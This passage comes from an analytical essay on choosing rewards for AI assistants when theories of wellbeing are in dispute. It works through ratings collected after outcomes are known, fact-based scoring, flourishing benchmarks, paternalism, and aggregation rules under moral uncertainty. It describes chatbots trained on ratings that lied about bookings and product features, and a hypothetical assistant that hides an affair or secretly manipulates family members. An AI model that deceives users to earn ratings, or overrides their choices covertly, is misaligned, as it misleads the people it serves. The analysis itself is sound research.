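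None of these three studies followed people long enough to see how their decisions turned out. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of a single session miss harms that build up over weeks, such as regret or growing reliance on the assistant. The paper reports no experiment, but the shoppers in *RLHS* show how much people's verdicts can change once they know the result.

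### Pleasing people and valuing pleasure

The chatbots that lied about televisions and bookings behaved as if only the user's belief mattered. Lang and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who see only part of what happens would lead us to expect this. But the chatbots might have learned only that "yes" is the best answer to any question about a feature, without representing anyone's beliefs.

An auditor can test for this by letting users see the booking tool's output in half of the conversations. If the assistant claims success only when the output is hidden, its behaviour depends on what the user can see. If it makes the claim in both halves, it has probably learned a crude habit of claiming success. Even an assistant that carefully tracks what users can see may use their beliefs only as a means to a high rating, without treating those beliefs as good for them.

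The pleasure gap is harder to find in this evidence. Naveed and Fain's email study comes closest to showing it, because people were less satisfied with the accurate version even though their final emails were about equally good. A system trained on that satisfaction would be rewarded for being pleasant. But people may also have believed that the more agreeable versions helped them more, in which case their beliefs differed as well as their pleasure.

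Conlon and Schwardmann asked about usefulness and enjoyment separately, as the second pair requires. In their experiment, usefulness and enjoyment fell together, so a reward fitted to either would have ranked the chatbots the same way. An auditor would need conversations in which the two differ, such as a dull one that people believe solved their problem and an entertaining one that they believe did not. If the reward model scores the entertaining one higher, it is closer to hedonism than to the belief-only view, provided people wanted their problem solved more than they wanted to be entertained.

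## Choosing a reward while the theory is in dispute

If tests show that the family assistant's reward depends only on what the wife believes, its designer will probably want to change the reward. The designer has several ways to do this and can combine them. But each one moves the reward towards a particular theory of wellbeing, and she can't wait for philosophers to agree on which is right.

### Asking people once they know the outcome

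One remedy is to collect feedback later. This helped the shopping chatbots in *RLHS*, where customers gave feedback after learning what they had bought. Collecting feedback later also favours informed-desire theories and Sumner's theory of authentic happiness.

But the deceived spouse never learns the facts. Suppose she would rate a happy marriage at 1 and a deception she had discovered at −10, and let $d$ be the chance that she discovers it before she gives her rating. An honest marriage gets 1. A deceived one gets on average

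$$(1 - d) - 10d = 1 - 11d$$

If $d$ is 5%, the average rating is 0.45, so the honest marriage rates clearly higher. If $d$ is zero, the two ratings are equal. A learner can also raise its score by hiding the affair better. Cutting $d$ from 5% to 1% raises the average rating to 0.89, even though the husband is just as unfaithful.

Developers could raise $d$ themselves by telling a random sample of users what really happened. Suppose an assistant gets a rating of 0 for admitting that a booking failed, and 1 for lying about it unless the user learns of the lie. If users who learn of it give −10, lying has a lower expected rating than admitting the failure once the developers tell more than one user in eleven. If users are only annoyed and give −1, the developers have to tell more than half of them. This is feasible for bookings, but for marriages researchers would have to investigate husbands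 and then tell their wives what they found.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to answer once that the other person is probably busy, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each reply separately would not penalize this pattern, and when the user later regrets the delay, that regret doesn't show which replies were at fault.

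Anderson and colleagues compare three training signals that might help, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with an open question instead of settling it too early. The second uses a model trained to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. The third uses people's judgements, collected over time, to favour whole conversations that lead to less regret.

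Of these options, only the cheapest could do much for the deceived spouse. It could penalize the assistant for explaining away the hotel receipt even if she never learned the truth, whereas the other two depend on regret that she will never express. But developers would have to check that the behaviour it rewards benefits people. For studies of outcomes, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but a wife unaware of the deception would give the same answers as a happily married one.

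### Scoring facts that someone can check

Anyone who could tell the user the truth could give that information to the reward model instead. The model could then score whether a booking exists, or whether the charity planted the tree, regardless of what the user believes. Scoring the facts that each user wants to be true follows desire-satisfaction theory, while scoring the same facts for everyone is closer to an objective list.

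A score made only of facts would give the assistant no reason to tell the wife anything, which is why a fact-only learner chose to reform her husband in secret. The designer should therefore add facts to the score while keeping what the wife knows and how she feels. The score will still favor desires whose satisfaction leaves a record. The wife may want a table for two and a husband who listens to her, but only the table leaves a record, so training will improve the bookings but not how well he listens.

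Some facts can be checked only by invading someone's privacy. To score fidelity, the assistant would have to track the husband's phone or read his messages, and he or his wife may object. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on when AI systems benefit the people they assist, describes a helper who puts a person's safety above her privacy, although she values her privacy more. A monitoring system then serves the helper's idea of her interests instead of her own. The designer may have to accept that the assistant won't know much of what matters in a marriage, and reward it for admitting this.

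### Adding separate goods

The designer could also reward several goods separately, so that the assistant gets credit for a user's knowledge, relationships and autonomy as well as her happiness. This favours objective-list theory. Some recent benchmarks, which researchers built to test assistants and not to train them, show what such lists contain:

- Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, score replies on character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability and faith.
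- Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, keep those seven headings but grade the replies by a Christian account of each.
- Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, turn 26 benchmarks into 809 tests. These cover fourteen areas of psychological, physical and social life, among them agency, learning, privacy and relationships. They say that no definitive list is attainable.
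- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, use the Greek word for flourishing as their title but test only for harms, such as flattery, pretended feelings and offers to take the place of human company.

Hilliard and colleagues started from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He picked goods that nearly everyone wants and that people seek for their own sake, so a desire theorist could accept most of his list as a summary of common desires. He added financial stability because it helps people keep the other goods. He left faith off his list because he regarded religious community as a route to flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues included it partly because research by the Barna Group found that people with an active faith tend to do better in other parts of life. That is evidence that faith is a useful means, not that it is good in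 itself. Their other reason, that communion with God is central to what flourishing means for many religious people, is more relevant.

How a benchmark defines a good matters as much as whether the good is on the list. Hilliard and colleagues define having close relationships as being content with one's relationships and finding them as satisfying as one would like. By that definition, the deceived spouse has excellent relationships, and so does a wife whom the assistant has talked into wanting an open marriage. If a designer copied this definition into a reward, the reward would nominally use an objective list but would be much closer to the belief-only view.

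Skytland and colleagues show how much a change of definition can affect the results. They graded 20 models' answers to the same 807 questions twice, once with the general rubric and once with a Christian one, in which relationships are covenants and money is entrusted to people for service. The Christian scores were about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith. They present these scores as a measure of fit with one outlook, not of correctness. A judge who considers marriage a covenant would presumably not let the wife's contentment make up for the affair.

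The designer must also weight the goods, and may do so without noticing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues pool their test conversations, so a benchmark with more tests counts for more. One taxonomy of harms supplies 109 of the 349 tests for bad behaviour. When they instead gave each benchmark equal weight, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from second to fourth of ten models at avoiding harm.

Hilliard and colleagues took the geometric mean of the seven scores, which is the seventh root of their product, to stop a model from making up for one neglected good with high scores elsewhere. A zero on any good makes the total zero, but milder neglect has much less effect. A model that scores 80 on six goods and 40 on the seventh has a geometric mean of about 72.5, compared with an ordinary average of 74.3.

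Huang and colleagues avoid most of these disputes by listing only harms. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could all agree that an assistant shouldn't flatter people or keep them talking for no good reason. But their list leaves a lot out. It mostly covers how the assistant presents itself and treats the user, and none of its requirements would stop the assistant from forging an innocent explanation for the hotel receipt.

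### The charge of paternalism

In one of the conversations that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated, a user asked for help deciding whether to relocate for a job. GPT-5.6 Terra offered questions and a way to compare the options. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and the model replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers count this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user, even though the user had asked it to. In this case, they put independent judgment, a good on the list, above what the user wanted.

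Critics of objective lists fear that some people will impose their views on others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks who should decide what goes on the list. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel asks how designers can avoid such imposition. He proposes that they look for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true morality and build it in. A designer who rewarded fidelity in every marriage because she was sure it was good for everyone would ignore that advice.

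A defender of lists can answer that a theory of wellbeing describes what is good for people, not what anyone may do to them. A doctor may be certain that her patient would be better off without cigarettes and still have no right to take them away. This answer works for the doctor, but a reward learner has no separate principle against interference unless its designer gives it one. If it maximizes only the list, it will take the cigarettes away whenever doing so raises its score.

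Other theories have the same problem. A learner that maximizes pleasure would connect the wife to the machine without asking her, and one that serves her informed desires may overrule her actual ones. According to *Positive Alignment*, even ordinary safety training contains values that developers don't acknowledge. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. With an objective list, the values are at least written down, so people can read and dispute them.

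*Artificial Persons* (2026) describes the worry that a person may not care about something that is supposed to be good for her, and traces it to a liberal concern for people's own conceptions of the good. Some objective-list theorists deny that people must care about a good to benefit from it. Others, such as Fletcher in a 2013 paper, design their lists to avoid the problem. Friendship suits this approach well, since nobody has a friend she doesn't care about. Fidelity suits it less well, because a man can be faithful to a wife who no longer cares whether he is.

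A more practical reply is to say when overriding someone is wrong. *Beneficent Intelligence* counts help as unjustified paternalism if, for instance, the helper has misjudged what the person values, or if the person is acting on well-informed, considered values rather than in ignorance. By this standard, the assistant may tell the deceived spouse about the receipt if she values the truth, because she is acting in ignorance. It must not refuse the machine to someone who understands it and has thought carefully about what she wants.

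### Leaving the choice to the person

Two proposals from 2026 rely heavily on the user's own choice. *Positive Alignment*, published in May, compares current safety research to a psychology that studies only mental illness. Preventing harm is necessary, but an assistant can follow every rule and still flatter people or weaken their judgment. The paper calls for systems that actively support flourishing. It recognizes four families of theory, treating perfectionism as separate from objective lists, and doesn't choose among them. It warns that training on a single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, could distort people's lives, since a good life may include struggle and even suffering.

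Nobody can be sure what makes a life good, so *Positive Alignment* recommends systems that express uncertainty and set out trade-offs for people to consider. One person might authorize an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, while another might choose one that only follows instructions. The paper contrasts such "consented guidance" with experts imposing goals on people.

This approach still favors some theories over others, even though it declines to choose one. Desire theorists, and objective-list theorists who value autonomy, can readily accept that people should direct their own lives. A hedonist has no reason to accept this for people who would choose less pleasure, except as a safeguard against designers' mistakes. *Positive Alignment* itself concedes that when values are fundamentally opposed, design becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

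The position paper that Anderson and colleagues published in August asks for something more specific. AI companies would keep their ordinary assistants but also offer a mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing, which users could turn on if they wished. The paper identifies three tensions that any such mode has to resolve:

- Over time, what pleases someone now may not serve her later. The new mode would measure delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards her goals.
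- Satisfying the user may harm other people, so the mode would limit such harms. The family assistant would have to consider the husband's privacy as well as his wife's curiosity.
- Guidance may conflict with autonomy. The user would choose between a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her and a coach that challenges her. The assistant could disagree, but it would have to give reasons, and she could overrule it.

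Anderson and colleagues say they don't require commitment to any single philosophical doctrine. But the long-term outcomes they list include less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs, and these can conflict. The deceived spouse's life does badly on accurate beliefs, but a developer who trained only on regret would still approve of it.

They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users can choose the mode, see its reasons and turn it off. They admit that some paternalism remains, because defaults and labels also steer people. Huang and colleagues similarly set a default that their assistant shouldn't pretend to have feelings, which an informed adult can override by asking for role-play.

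The designer could withhold the machine unless an informed person asks for it, because a person can learn what the machine does, decide, and forget the decision afterwards. This rule is harder to apply to deception about a particular fact. If the assistant asks the wife whether she would like it to hide her husband's affair, the question reveals the affair. It would have to ask in advance, in general terms, whether she would want to know. It would also have to ask every user, because asking only after it found a hotel receipt would suggest that there was something to hide.

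The designer should use the answer to limit what the assistant may do, but should not reward the assistant for getting consent, since that would give it a reason to produce consent. Even so, a wife who said at thirty that she would rather not know might feel differently at fifty, and the assistant can hardly ask her again when it matters.

### Two options and an uncertain theory

A designer who can't decide between theories may try to give each of them some weight. Suppose the assistant can offer only open repair or the experience machine. Repair is worth 2 on hedonism and 6 on a desire theory, while the machine is worth 10 and 0. If $p$ is her credence in hedonism, meaning the probability she gives it, the expected scores are

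$$\text{repair} = 2p + 6(1 - p) = 6 - 4p, \qquad \text{machine} = 10p$$

If the designer's credence in hedonism is 20% and the machine's pleasure is 10, repair scores 5.2 and the machine scores 2.0. At that pleasure, the machine scores higher once her credence exceeds $6/14$, or about 43%. If her credence stays at 20%, a machine with a pleasure of $h$ scores $0.2h$, which is higher than repair once $h$ exceeds 26. A designer who thinks that hedonism is probably false would therefore still choose the machine if it were pleasant enough.

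These results depend on a number that she made up. When the assistant had five options, repair scored 0.60 on the fact-only desire theory, because it had a 60% chance of success. The 6 is that score multiplied by ten. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which options it favours, so a desire theorist has no reason to object to either version. But with the original 0.60, repair gets

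$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.88$$

and the machine, still at 2.0, wins easily. For repair to win, the designer has to multiply by more than about 3.3.

When she chooses the multiplier, she decides how much pleasure under one theory matters as much as a faithful husband under the other. She can't get the answer from either theory, because each scores lives only on its own scale. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

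She could try to avoid it by stretching both scales to run from 0, for the worst available option, to 1, for the best. Repair then scores 0 on hedonism and 1 on the desire theory, and the machine scores the reverse, so the theory with more than 50% of her credence always wins. Extra pleasure in the machine makes no difference, but adding an option that nobody would choose can. If a third option would give the wife −90 points of pleasure and leave the affair as it is, repair scores 0.92 on the stretched hedonist scale and wins unless credence in hedonism exceeds about 93%.

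### Caps, products and vetoes

Gabriel mentions satisficing, an alternative to maximizing that requires only that people have enough of certain goods. He also describes "quantilizers", a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for agents that treat all the options in a top tier as equally good. A cap applies a similar idea to uncertainty between theories. If the designer caps pleasure at 6, as she could on the objective list, the machine scores $6p$ and ranks first only when the credence $p$ is above 60%. She still needs the multiplier and must also defend the cap.

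The geometric mean that Hilliard and colleagues use for goods could also combine theories, with each theory's credence as its exponent. At a 20% credence in hedonism, repair scores $2^{0.2} \times 6^{0.8}$, or about 4.8. The machine scores $10^{0.2} \times 0^{0.8}$, which is zero however much pleasure it gives. The advantage over a sum is that the designer doesn't need to compare the theories' units. Multiplying all the desire theory's scores by ten multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the winner stays the same.

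She does need to know where zero is. If she adds one point to both desire scores, which changes nothing for a desire theorist, the machine can win again, but only if its pleasure score exceeds 4,802. The method also does not work with negative scores, such as the wife's pleasure score if repair fails.

The designer can instead use a veto, ruling out any option that would be seriously bad for the person on any theory she takes seriously, then picking from what remains. The machine's desire score of 0 reflects only the marriage. A lifetime inside would also frustrate the wife's desires about her children, friends and work, so a desire theorist would probably call it seriously bad. Repair gives her less pleasure than the machine would, but a hedonist needn't call 2 points seriously bad. Repair is then the only option left, no matter how much pleasure the machine would give or how much credence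 the designer has in hedonism.

To apply a veto, the designer sets a threshold within each theory for what counts as seriously bad, so she never has to convert one theory's points into another's. She must still decide which theories get a veto, because if every theory has one, however implausible, the vetoes may block every option. The rule can also block too much if she applies it to each possible outcome instead of the average. For example, repair has a 40% chance of leaving the wife at −4, which a hedonist may well call seriously bad.

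The table shows which option each rule selects, assuming that only the desire theory vetoes the machine.

| Rule | Credence 20%, machine pleasure 10 | Credence 20%, machine pleasure 100 | Credence 50%, machine pleasure 10 | What the designer must settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Repair | Machine | Machine | How the theories' units compare |
| Weighted sum with pleasure capped at 6 | Repair | Repair | Repair | The units and the cap |
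| Scales stretched from 0 to 1 | Repair | Repair | Tie | Which options to include |
| Geometric mean | Repair | Repair | Repair | Where each theory's zero lies |
| Veto | Repair | Repair | Repair | What is seriously bad, and on which theories |

The veto is probably the best of these for engineered experience that could take over someone's life, because a mistake there could do so much harm and the rule doesn't depend on an invented exchange rate. It is little use for small deceptions, because hardly any theory implies that one forged message is seriously bad. A thousand of them could still add up to a false marriage, so the designer would have to apply the rule to the assistant's whole policy. Training also may not enforce the veto reliably. Gabriel notes that it may be hard to guarantee that a system respects rights if it learns mainly by optimizing a score, and a veto is the same kind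 of limit.

All five rules treat the decision as final, but the wife can try repair this year and still enter the machine next year, while a lifetime in the machine rules out repair. Take the case where the weighted sum favours the machine by 5 to 4, at a credence of 50%, and let the scores be yearly averages over twenty years. If the designer knew which theory was true, she could choose the machine on hedonism and repair on the desire theory, for an average of 8. Let $q$ be the chance that she finds out during a year of repair. Waiting for that year is then worth

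$$\frac{4 + 19\,(5 + 3q)}{20}$$

which is more than 5 as long as $q$ is above about 1.8%. The case for waiting is weaker if people can leave the machine. But a wife who has forgotten entering it won't ask to leave, so somebody outside would have to decide when to bring her back.
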